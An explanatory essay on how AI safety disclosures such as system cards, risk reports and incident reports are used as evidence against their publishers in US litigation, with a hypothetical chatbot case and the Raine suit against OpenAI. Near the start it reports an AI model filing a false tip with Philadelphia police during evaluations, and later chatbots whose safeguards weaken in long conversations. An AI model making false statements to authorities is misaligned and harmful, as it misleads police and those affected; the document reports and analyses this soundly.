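# How AI safety disclosures are used against the companies that publish them

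## What AI developers publish about safety, and for whom

Companies that build large AI models publish many safety disclosures. A safety disclosure is anything a developer publishes or files about its systems' risks, test results, known weaknesses, failures or safeguards, including rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Engineers, customers and regulators read these disclosures. People who want to sue the company, restrict it or stop its research also read them and quote what they find. This may push developers towards safer conduct, but it may also lead them to publish less.

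A safety disclosure can end up in a lawsuit against the company that published it, as happened in 2026. On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and falsely claimed to have seen someone matching a description. The model was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic found the episode on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days later. The police department called the delay "unacceptable" in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). On 12 November, a group of nonprofits sued five AI companies to block further development of the most advanced systems, according to Claims Journal's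 *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions the false tip in its first paragraph. The footnote cites ABC News, so the story had passed through a police press office and a newsroom before it reached the court.

### The documents

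The oldest of the standard documents is the model card, a short statement of what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed that developers attach a card of one or two pages to every model they release. One of their examples was commercial face recognition software that had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. They complained that such errors became known only after the software was in use and the people it failed had spoken up.

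The model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed has nine parts: basic details (who built the model, when, and which version), intended uses, factors across which performance might vary (such as demographic group or physical environment), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The part on intended uses also lists out-of-scope uses, which they modelled on the warning labels on food and toys. The developer writes the card, and they said explicitly that it need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

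A product often combines several models with filters and other software, so a card for one model describes little of the whole. The system card was meant to fill that gap. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), defines it as a disclosure about how an entire AI system performs a specific task. The term now usually refers to the long report on capabilities, safety tests and safeguards that a developer issues with a major model.

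Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers a typical range of topics: weapons-related knowledge, hacking, automated AI research, harmful requests, child safety, elections and the model's behaviour when it operates a computer by itself. Some of the results are unflattering. In one set of computer-use tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate among the models Anthropic compared. Anthropic reports in the same sentence that the model was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, and it ran the tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production. A hostile reader can quote the refusal rate without mentioning either fact.

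A safety framework sets out how a developer will assess severe risks and what it will do at given risk levels. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its version the Frontier Safety Framework. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability thresholds and the protections attached to each. One threshold is the ability to help people with an undergraduate science background make chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach it, Anthropic undertakes to maintain filters on the model's use, controls on who may bypass them, and defences against theft of the model. Anthropic is careful about what it promises. It describes the goals in its accompanying safety roadmap as "not hard commitments" and declines to follow its own recommendations for the industry unilaterally. This care matters because an opponent can measure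 a company's conduct against a promise more easily than against an aspiration.

Risk reports are newer and longer. Anthropic published a pilot in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the main text, two named colleagues reviewed it internally, and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wrote an outside review. The first full edition was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February. It differs from a system card by assessing the company's activities as a whole, including models that only staff can use, by examining the safeguards along with the models, and by giving an overall judgement. For example, it judged the risk of an AI model sabotaging the organisation that uses it to be "very low but not negligible".

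By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had reached 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In one section, Claude reviews the report's assessment of Claude models. Anthropic's transparency pages explain that risk reports go to the company's board and to the trust that helps elect it. Outside reviewers also receive them, and the public gets a redacted version.

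Incident reports describe particular events. Companies publish some voluntarily, like the one on the Philadelphia tip, and send others confidentially to a regulator because the law requires it. In the October report, Anthropic sorted its cases into four groups and withheld the names of the organisations involved. It also gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had already notified the government agencies concerned and briefed the White House.

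### The readers their authors had in mind

"Model Cards for Model Reporting", by Mitchell and colleagues, lists seven kinds of reader for a model card: practitioners, developers of other models, programmers who build on the model, organisations deciding whether to adopt it, individuals with some technical knowledge, policymakers, and "impacted individuals". Policymakers could learn how a system may fail in ways that affect people, and impacted individuals could use the card "to pursue remedies". A remedy could be an apology or a corrected decision as well as damages. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless expected people harmed by a model to use its card against the developer. People who object to the use of safety disclosures in lawsuits sometimes call it unintended, which is only partly right for model cards.

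Partnership on AI's *Research Themes on Documentation for Transparency*, from a nonprofit coalition that includes AI companies, also lists activists and policymakers among the people documentation should equip to call out misuse. When NTIA asked for comments on AI accountability, the software foundation Mozilla wrote that model cards could give regulators a starting point for investigations. Google DeepMind, which publishes model cards, listed regulators among their users and suggested adding technical detail for expert readers such as consumer protection bodies. The US Chamber of Commerce instead wanted documents that the average person could understand, while Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, thought some disclosures should go only to regulators and business customers, not the public. Researchers at Berkeley wrote that long model and system cards were important but were not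 serving the people the systems affect.

These lists seem to leave out shareholders who claim that the company misled the market, competitors looking for a selling point, and campaign groups that ask a judge to halt a whole line of research. The 2018 card also had a much narrower scope, covering questions such as whether a smile detector works equally well on men and women. A document in which a company estimates how much it might contribute to a global catastrophe gives an opponent far more to use. Regulators and injured people who use a safety disclosure are therefore using it much as originally intended, while investors are not. The November lawsuit falls somewhere in between.

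### What the law now compels

Model and system cards began as voluntary documents, so publishers chose what to include. NTIA compared several. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one web archive, but the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a "new mix" of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to disclose the size, hardware or training method of GPT-4. Legislators have since required developers to disclose a minimum of information, some of it publicly and some confidentially.

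| Measure | What the developer must publish | What goes only to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework; a transparency report with each new frontier model | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use; critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| California AB 2013 | Documentation of training data: sources, collection dates, presence of copyrighted or personal information | Nothing |
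| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety framework, with material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days; a transparency report at or before release | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 where death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full framework and model report; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

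SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their heaviest duties on the largest developers. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster, a law firm, in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). Signing the EU code is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, and the Act itself requires a public summary of training content. Connecticut's SB 5 is aimed at a different audience. It requires large developers to give their own officers and directors a quarterly summary of staff reports about catastrophic risk. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, describe this requirement in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* and expect plaintiffs to look for such summaries.

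Voluntary and compulsory disclosures overlap more than the table shows. Companies invented system cards for their own purposes, but under both SB 53 and the RAISE Act a system card can now serve as the legally required transparency report. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and exempts the confidential filings from California's public records law.

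Anthropic has responded by keeping two frameworks. Its transparency pages describe the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework as the document for SB 53. A footnote in the Responsible Scaling Policy states that "catastrophic risk" has its plain meaning there, not a statutory one. Whatever the motive, the separation gives an opponent less to use against the company, because courts tend to hold a company to the official definition of a technical term it uses.

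On its face, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report the Philadelphia tip. The statute's critical safety incidents involve death, bodily injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, and a false tip that ended up in a spam folder involves none of these. A nervous company could drop disclosures that the law does not require, so those are the natural place to look for a change in behaviour.

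### Adversarial use and the course of a lawsuit

Adversarial use means that someone with opposing interests uses a disclosure against its author. The term does not imply bad faith; the quotation may be accurate and the grievance sound. Injured people and their families look for proof that the company knew of a danger. Attorneys general, the chief law officers of the US states, enforce consumer protection statutes, and California's also enforces SB 53. Investors sue when bad news contradicts what a company told them. Pao and colleagues report that the consultancy Cornerstone Research counted 16 such AI-related class actions in 2025, more than double the number in 2023. Campaigners quote disclosures to win over the public and sometimes, as in November, a judge. Rivals can use a company's admitted weakness to sell their own products, and governments read disclosures both as regulators and as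 customers.

Many of these disputes end up in US courts, where a company's published documents are especially useful early in a case. A lawsuit opens with a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and the law the defendant is supposed to have broken. The defendant will often file a motion to dismiss, asking the judge to end the case because the allegations, even if true, give the plaintiff no valid claim. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, when each side can compel the other to hand over documents. Until then, the plaintiff has few of the company's internal papers, and whatever the company has published about itself may be the best material available.

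Pao and colleagues describe one such case. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Investors sued in December, alleging that the companies had misled them about the technology and the accident. The judge compared Cruise's public account with what it had to report to regulators, and in March 2025 let key claims go forward. The ruling established only that the case could continue, but it also brought discovery closer. This is why companies worry about their drafts, test logs and internal messages as well as what they publish.

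### Two hypotheses

There are two predictions about how using disclosures against developers affects them. The accountability effect is safer conduct, redress or correction that follows because a disclosure could be used against its author. The chilling effect is a loss of disclosure, testing or written candour caused by fear of how the record will be used. Both can occur in the same company at the same time, and the advice that Pao and colleagues give their clients could encourage both. They advise documenting the factual basis for every claim about AI before making it, which makes a company more accurate. They also advise using plain, nontechnical language in public statements because opponents will find it harder to test, which may lead to boilerplate, wording so general that a reader learns little about the particular product.

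Evidence of an accountability effect would be a payment, a correction or a change in safety practice, together with some reason to think the company would not have done it anyway, such as a settlement term, an internal memo, or inaction at similar companies that faced no such pressure. A lawsuit or a bad headline is not enough. The Philadelphia case shows how hard the effect is to establish. Anthropic did change its practice by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations, but it announced the suspension in the disclosure itself, a month before the lawsuit. That timing is consistent with the company acting because it expected criticism, or with its engineers simply seeing a problem and fixing it.

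A chilling effect would appear as a loss of detail where the law leaves the developer a choice. The loss would follow a lawsuit or a comparable threat and be larger at the companies most exposed to it. Testimony or documents naming legal risk as the reason would strengthen the case considerably. Page counts are a poor guide, since a 186-page report can be less candid than a two-page card. A loss of detail can also have causes other than fear of opponents. Meta's card for LLaMA 2 contained less information than its predecessor, but competition or secrecy about training methods could produce the same result. NTIA remarked that readers of such documents struggle to tell whether a developer is obscuring something or does not know it. It is harder still to detect that a company chose not to run a test, because there is no report to compare with last year's, and outsiders would normally learn of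 the decision only from an employee or through legal discovery.

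## How a published safety statement works as evidence in court

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot's system card includes the sentence "in 2% of test conversations the model affirmed a user's delusion". Before release, the developer ran 1,000 conversations in which a simulated user expressed a delusional belief, and the model agreed in 20 of them. A few months after release, a man tells the chatbot that his doctors are poisoning him. The chatbot agrees, he stops taking his heart medication, and he has a stroke. He sues the developer, and his lawyer finds the sentence in the system card.

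How much a published safety statement helps a plaintiff depends on the stage of the case and on what the plaintiff is trying to prove. The relevant rules are those of the US federal courts and of California, where several of the largest AI developers are headquartered.

### Surviving the motion to dismiss

In federal court, a complaint has to contain enough specific facts to make the claim plausible. A judge can disregard a bare assertion that a chatbot was unsafe and that the company knew it. The plaintiff probably has a record of what the chatbot told him, but he has no evidence of what the company knew, because that information is in files he cannot get before discovery.

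Legal scholars criticized this circular problem well before chatbots existed. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) cite Alexander Reinert's argument that modern pleading standards systematically bar sound claims when the defendant holds all the information. They also cite Samuel Issacharoff and Geoffrey Miller's proposal that defendants be required to disclose key facts before seeking dismissal.

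Cen and her co-authors studied 13 cases or groups of cases about automated systems. They started from cases they already knew and from a casebook and news reports, then followed citations in both directions and searched with AI-assisted legal research tools. For each case they recorded what evidence the challenger requested and received, and which of ten recurring features of disputes over access were present. Many of the cases ended before trial. The researchers describe a "Catch-22" in which the challenger needs some evidence to justify a request for evidence, but the company need not hand any over until the request is justified. When courts did order disclosure and it exposed clear flaws, the parties often settled.

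Challengers sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, in 24 proceedings, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. Those were criminal cases about the reliability of the prosecution's evidence, so we can infer little from them about how a civil claim against a chatbot company would fare. The 13 hand-picked AI cases show how claims fail for lack of proof, but not how often. One of them also shows a way around the problem.

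In that case, plaintiffs alleged that the insurer UnitedHealth had used an algorithm called nH Predict to override doctors' decisions about whether patients should receive care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs could not examine how the algorithm worked, but they had the insurer's coverage documents, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. Their contract claims went forward because of that promise. Cen and colleagues report that in discovery the court denied the plaintiffs the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines but granted their other requests.

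The 2% sentence could help the man with the stroke in a similar way. His complaint can now allege that the company tested for this behaviour before release, found it, measured it and released the model anyway, and he can cite a source for each claim. The developer's best reply is to point to the rest of the card, because the judge can usually read the whole of a document that a complaint relies on. The next paragraph might report that the previous model affirmed delusions in 9% of the same tests, which would make the company look more careful. That will rarely end the case, because at this stage the judge has to draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour.

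### Asking for the records behind the sentence

Once discovery begins, the lawyer knows what to request: the 1,000 transcripts, the graders' instructions, the results for earlier versions, and any messages in which someone decided that 2% was acceptable. One document often leads to another. According to Cen and colleagues, authors suing Meta over copyright learned of an internal database showing approvals of data sources only because a document Meta had handed over linked to it.

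Publication can also help the company resist these requests. In 2015 a California appeals court refused a criminal defendant access to TrueAllele's source code, partly because patents and published articles already described the method. An AI developer could similarly argue that its system card describes the delusion test well enough and that the transcripts would add only expense. A more detailed card would make this argument more persuasive.

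A New Jersey court rejected that reasoning in 2021 and ordered access to TrueAllele's code. The court noted that the program's own developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies. The defence could also point to FST, a similar program, where a code audit had exposed a design choice that nobody could have found from the documentation. The man's lawyer would similarly argue that the company wrote the system card itself, and that a summary of a test can leave out an important flaw.

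Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges facing such disputes. The judge first asks whether the plaintiff could prove the claim with what he already has, or could not prove it even with everything the company has. Either answer ends the request. The judge then compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access that would let the plaintiff reproduce the facts his claim rests on. The request passes if

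benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access ÷ risk of baseline access

Benefit means roughly what the plaintiff would have to spend to get equivalent access himself. Risk means what the company could lose, taking into account how likely the loss is. In the third step, the company may offer a functionally equivalent substitute if it does not lower the ratio.

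For the man with the stroke, the baseline might be permission to query the version of the model he used. The transcripts would probably pass the second step, since they would be expensive to recreate and contain no real user's secrets. A request for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would probably fail it. The test is hard to apply because the judge has to estimate four quantities in the same units, and the company knows far more than the judge about at least two of them.

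### Putting the sentence before a jury

Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. They do so partly because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement. A system card is an out-of-court statement, but under *Rule 801* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an opposing party's own statement is not hearsay. *Section 1220* of the California Evidence Code (2024) admits such a statement as an exception to the hearsay rule. The man can therefore offer the sentence as proof that the model affirmed delusions in 2% of the tests.

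The rule favors plaintiffs. The committee that drafted Rule 801 wrote that a party's own statement needs no guarantee of trustworthiness, because its use follows from the adversary system. The statement does not have to admit fault, so plaintiffs can use a line in a results table as well as an apology. Under the California rule, the statement can be an opinion or can repeat hearsay, according to *Exception—Party's own admission*, a chapter of a legal practice guide.

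The federal rule also covers unpublished statements by employees, provided they concern matters within the employees' jobs and were made while they held those jobs. Courts used to exclude many of these because, as the drafting committee noted, few employers hire people to make damaging statements. If an engineer wrote to a colleague that "2% is going to hurt somebody", a plaintiff's lawyer could probably use the message. The committee also considered a company's books and records usable against it, even if the company never meant outsiders to see them. California may be narrower here, since its rule on authorised statements covers those made "for" the party, which might mean only statements to outsiders. A company can also adopt someone else's statement, so if a developer endorses an outside evaluator's findings, a court may treat them as the developer's own.

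These rules give lawyers a reason to use the original disclosure rather than news coverage of it. Citing ABC News for the Philadelphia tip was acceptable in the November complaint, but at trial a news article would raise a hearsay problem that Anthropic's own report would not.

The developer can still object that the tests were too different from the man's conversation. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court of California considered a similar objection about a vehicle whose gear box had broken. The trial judge had let experts describe two other accidents involving the same model. The court held that evidence of other accidents can prove a defect, its cause or the maker's knowledge of it if the circumstances are similar and not too remote. It allowed the testimony because the experts had compared the physical properties of the gear boxes, which were all made of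 the same aluminium alloy.

The two sides would argue about a test conversation much as they would about an accident. The developer would say that its simulated users wrote five short messages, while the man talked to the chatbot for six weeks, or that the tests ran without the product's safeguards. The man's expert would say that the same model responded in the same way to the same kind of belief. Even if the judge admits the sentence, the developer may call witnesses to explain or contradict it, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

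### What the sentence can prove

Plaintiffs usually plead several legal theories. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, lists nine causes of action in a single suit over ChatGPT, including negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition. The 2% sentence fits some of these theories much better than others.

A published safety statement can be good evidence for at least part of a negligence claim. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and a company that measured a behaviour can hardly claim it was unforeseeable. The argument is stronger when the product has many users. If people with delusions hold 50,000 conversations a month with a chatbot that affirmed delusions in 2% of tests, it would affirm them in about 1,000 conversations a month, assuming the tests resemble real use.

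Other companies' published statements matter to a separate question, whether the company took reasonable care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that US courts consider customs and standards when they judge care but do not treat them as decisive. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI standards, such as the US standards agency NIST's risk management framework, already carry some legal force. By the same logic, if three rivals report rates below 0.5% on similar tests, the man can use their system cards to argue that 2% was careless. The developer could answer that the tests measure different things, which would often be true of today's safety tests.

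Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. The rule in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Strict Products Liability*, makes a manufacturer liable if its product has a defect that injures someone. A plaintiff can try to show that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, or that its risks outweighed its benefits when a safer design was feasible. The 2% figure is evidence of risk, but it does not identify a safer design. If the card also reports that an extra filter cut the rate to 0.3%, and the developer released the product without the filter, the man can use the company's own statement as evidence of a safer design. He would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product, which is contested.

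In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company knew or could have known of a danger and did not adequately tell users about it. A published safety statement describing the danger proves that the company knew, though the company will say that the statement also warned users.

The sentence contains no promise, so it is little use for showing that the company broke one. Other statements in the same card might be more useful. Under the doctrine of voluntary undertaking, someone who takes on a safety task to protect others can be liable for doing it badly if that increases the danger or if people relied on it. A statement such as "we monitor conversations for signs of delusion and direct users to help" could support such a claim if the company had switched the monitoring off. A product description can also become a warranty. In *Greenman*, the court let a claim based on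 a manufacturer's brochure stand.

Consumer protection law prohibits misleading statements to customers. An accurate test result does not mislead anyone, so the man would need to show that it conflicts with something else the company said. If an advertisement called the chatbot a safe companion for people in distress, the 2% sentence would be good evidence that the company knew the claim was misleading. Investors can use the same kind of conflict in a securities fraud suit.

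The sentence could also affect punitive damages, which a jury awards to punish a defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff. In California, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The figure shows that the company knew about the danger, but disregard is harder to prove against a company that reduced the rate from 9% and then published the remaining rate.

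### What it leaves unproved

The sentence cannot show that the chatbot caused the stroke. The man first needs his chat log, because a 2% rate alone suggests that the model probably did not affirm any particular delusion. He then has to show that he would have kept taking his medication if the chatbot had answered differently. The developer will say that he would have stopped anyway, because he already believed that his doctors were poisoning him when he typed his first message. The evidence on this will come from his family, his doctors and the timing of his messages. If he also claims that the company deceived him, he will usually have to show that he saw and relied on what it said, and few people read a system card before using a chatbot.

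Courts also distinguish between factual claims and vague praise. A plaintiff generally cannot sue over a statement like "we care deeply about safety", since no reasonable customer would rely on it as a fact. The 2% figure is specific enough to check, so this rule does not protect the developer.

### Fixes and analyses made after the injury

Suppose that after the stroke, the developer retrains the model, which lowers the rate to 0.2%, and publishes an analysis of why the earlier version agreed with delusional users. The man wants the jury to see both the retraining and the analysis.

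Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would probably keep out the retraining. When someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. The drafting committee reasoned that a repair is weak evidence of fault, since people also make repairs after pure accidents, and learning to do better does not show that they were careless before. More importantly, the committee thought that admitting such evidence would discourage people from making things safer. That prediction was about repairs, not disclosure.

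The federal rule against using later safety measures to prove fault has exceptions. A plaintiff may use a later measure to contradict a witness or, if the defendant disputes the point, to show that a precaution was feasible. California's section 1151 has similar exceptions, and in *Subsequent remedial measures*, Schwartz (2017) advises fellow plaintiffs' lawyers to encourage defendants to make the denials that allow this evidence in. Suppose a developer cut its model's failure rate from 2% to 0.2% after the injury. If its chief scientist testifies that nobody could have got the rate below 2%, the jury will probably hear about the later figure. A well-advised developer will therefore concede that a lower rate was possible.

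California also differs on strict liability, because of the *Ault* decision. Darrell Ault was a passenger in a vehicle that plunged 500 feet into a canyon in 1964. Three years later the manufacturer switched from aluminium to iron gear boxes, and a jury that heard about the change awarded him $700,000. The Supreme Court of California upheld the verdict. Section 1151 excludes evidence of later repairs when the plaintiff offers it to prove "negligence or culpable conduct", and the majority held that strict liability requires neither. The majority also considered it "manifestly unrealistic" that a mass producer would forgo an improvement, and risk countless more lawsuits, just to keep evidence from one plaintiff.

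Justice Clark dissented, writing that manufacturers change products for many reasons, including cost and appearance, and that a jury may give a single change far too much weight. A 1997 amendment made the federal rule expressly cover product defects, which is closer to Clark's view. As a result, on his strict liability claim, the man might be able to tell a jury about the retraining in California state court but not in federal court.

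The majority in *Ault* argued from incentives and had no data on what manufacturers do. Its argument is also less convincing for disclosures than for repairs. A manufacturer that keeps a bad gear box will face more accidents and lawsuits, but a developer that fixes its model and writes nothing about the old one gets the benefit of the fix without creating evidence against itself.

The published analysis is harder to keep out of evidence than the retraining. Retraining would have made the stroke less likely, but explaining the failure would not have done so by itself. The committee's examples of measures are repairs, safety devices, changes to company rules and the dismissal of employees, all of which change something. Some federal appeals courts have used this reasoning to admit test reports prepared after an accident. Unless a privilege protected the analysis, a judge could therefore admit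 the developer's account of what went wrong and exclude its account of what it changed. One objection is that a company usually has to investigate before it can fix anything, so a rule meant to encourage fixes arguably ought to protect the investigation too.

A court's decision on this may depend on whether it generally reads rules literally or by their purpose. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan 2023) contrasts two medical device cases. In *Chlopek*, a federal appeals court applied the rule's text literally and excluded evidence of a new warning label without asking why the company had added it. In *Davol*, a trial judge considered the rule's purpose and required some causal connection between the measure and the injury, because otherwise a company could keep out evidence of a change it made ten years later for unrelated reasons. McQuillan prefers the second approach.

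The difference could be large for AI companies, which update models constantly. Under *Chlopek*, a routine update that happened to lower the delusion rate would count as a protected measure, while under *Davol* the developer would have to connect the update to the kind of harm the man suffered. The two positions might reverse if the evidence were an analysis instead of an update. A literal reader could say that an analysis is not a measure that would have prevented anything, while a judge who cares about purpose could worry that admitting it would discourage investigations.

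Rule 407 does not apply to the original 2% sentence, because the developer published it before the stroke. According to the committee's 1997 note, the rule covers only measures taken after the event that caused the injury. It therefore does not protect candid statements made at release, when developers publish most of their system cards.

### What the developer gains from having written it

The developer will also want to use the sentence, but the hearsay rules help it less. A party cannot use the opposing-party rule to introduce its own statements, according to an evidence outline from Indiana University. To prove that it ran 1,000 tests and that the rate was 2%, the developer will generally need either an employee to testify and face cross-examination or a hearsay exception, such as the one for routine business records.

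A developer can show the jury its published safety statement to prove that it warned the public about a risk, because a statement is not hearsay if it matters only because someone made it. It is harder to show that the warning was adequate. A user in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to read a sentence deep inside a long technical report. The warning would be a better defense against a business that built its own product on the model and had engineers who read such reports. A warning can also shift some of the blame to the plaintiff, because the Supreme Court of California held in *Daly v. General Motors* that a plaintiff's own carelessness can count in strict liability cases. That would help the developer more if the user had seen and understood a clear notice on the screen.

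A published safety statement is probably most valuable to the developer as evidence of care. It can show that the developer looked for a problem, reduced it and told the public how much remained, which is a good answer to a claim for punitive damages or an accusation of concealment. NTIA wrote in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that information about AI systems can make it easier for injured people to bring cases, and that companies facing lawsuits can also benefit from more information about "defensible processes".

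Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability overall. Their best evidence comes from research on nuclear security, in which judges, attorneys and insurers agreed that good governance records can reduce a nuclear operator's exposure and improve its access to insurance. This makes the idea worth taking seriously, but the research reports what professionals expect in a heavily regulated industry with a statutory cap on accident liability, and it does not show that AI developers who document more lose fewer cases.

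### The same case without the sentence

If the developer had run the test but kept the result private, the man would still have his chat log, and he could add complaints from other users, outside research and rival companies' system cards. He could also hire an expert to repeat the test, unless the developer had retired the model. His negligence and failure-to-warn claims could still proceed on the theory that the developer should have known, and his strict liability claim does not depend on knowledge. But he would have no direct evidence that the developer did know, so his claim for punitive damages would be weak and the judge would be more likely to dismiss parts of the case.

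Keeping a test result secret improves a developer's chances early in a case, but if the plaintiff reaches discovery anyway, the developer would be in a worse position than if it had published the result. The plaintiff's lawyer could request the result, and the jury would hear that the company had measured the danger and said nothing.

The company may also never have run the test. Cen and colleagues describe a challenge to a formula used to set Medicaid budgets, in which a court ordered full access but the state agency had no records of accuracy or bias testing because it had done none. In a discrimination suit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, the court accepted the company's statement that no evaluation data existed. Without a test result, the man would have to show that a reasonable developer would have tested for delusions, perhaps by pointing to rivals that did,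 and pay experts to produce the number that the system card would have given him for free. He would still face the question of whether he would have stopped taking his medication anyway, which the 2% sentence would not have helped him answer.

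## What lawsuits against AI developers have taken from safety disclosures

A lawsuit over ChatGPT relies on a number much like the hypothetical 2%. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with the chatbot. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes a score of 73.5% from a system card that OpenAI had published less than three weeks before they sued.

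By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and nine US states had also sued it. The lawyers in these cases vary widely in how much they use OpenAI's safety disclosures, and they don't always use them accurately. A complaint gives only one side's allegations, so its quotations are worth checking against their original context and the dates.

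### What the Raines quote

The 73.5% score for GPT-4o, the earlier model Adam had used, comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, dated 7 August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in tests that asked a single harmful question, but 73.5% in newer tests with several exchanges in each conversation. The Raines argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o for long conversations but tested it almost entirely on isolated questions, which created an "illusion of perfect safety scores" and hid the danger.

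The score is good evidence that the single-question tests missed a serious weakness. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew while Adam was alive, because the card came out four months after he died and the passage the Raines rely on gives no date for the longer tests. The newer tests may also have used harder questions, so conversation length may explain only part of the drop. OpenAI published the result itself, which makes it harder to accuse the company of concealment. The Raines could answer that OpenAI reported the poor score only when it had a successor to GPT-4o ready to release.

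OpenAI made another admission in a blog post on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines first filed suit. It said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that broke its rules. The Raines describe this as an admission that the safeguards "degrade" in multi-turn conversations, a category that includes almost every conversation. They leave out OpenAI's "sometimes" and "may". They also infer that OpenAI deliberately kept the product on the market after learning of the flaw. OpenAI's phrase "We have learned over time" suggests that it knew before August, but not that it knew before April.

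Elsewhere in the complaint, the Raines call OpenAI's admission about long conversations a distraction. They argue that long conversations can't be the real problem because ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning, even in a first exchange. They blame a deliberate change in OpenAI's rules instead. Plaintiffs may plead alternative theories, but OpenAI's lawyers will be able to quote the family's own doubts about the admission.

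The family can trace the change because OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, its rulebook for how ChatGPT should behave. Guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for inappropriate content, including anything that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". Under the first Model Spec, from May 2024, ChatGPT was supposed to give users with mental health problems a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources where applicable, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI left suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered them under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations. It kept a rule that ChatGPT must not encourage or enable self-harm.

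The Raines conclude that OpenAI abolished a rule against any discussion of suicide in order to keep users engaged, but the text they quote supports a narrower claim. The 2022 rule covered content that promotes self-harm. A teenager who says he feels suicidal is not asking for such content, so the rule may never have applied to him. The Raines themselves write elsewhere that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests. In their introduction, they quote the instructions to make users feel heard and to stay in the conversation but omit the mention of crisis resources between them, though they quote the whole passage later.

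Another lawsuit casts doubt on their reading. Kristie Carrier's *Complaint* (2026) concerns her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who killed herself in July 2025. In March 2024, while the 2022 guidelines still applied, Alice asked ChatGPT how to deal with suicidal thoughts. Instead of refusing, ChatGPT suggested that she call a helpline, talk to someone she trusted and make a safety plan. Carrier calls this response appropriate.

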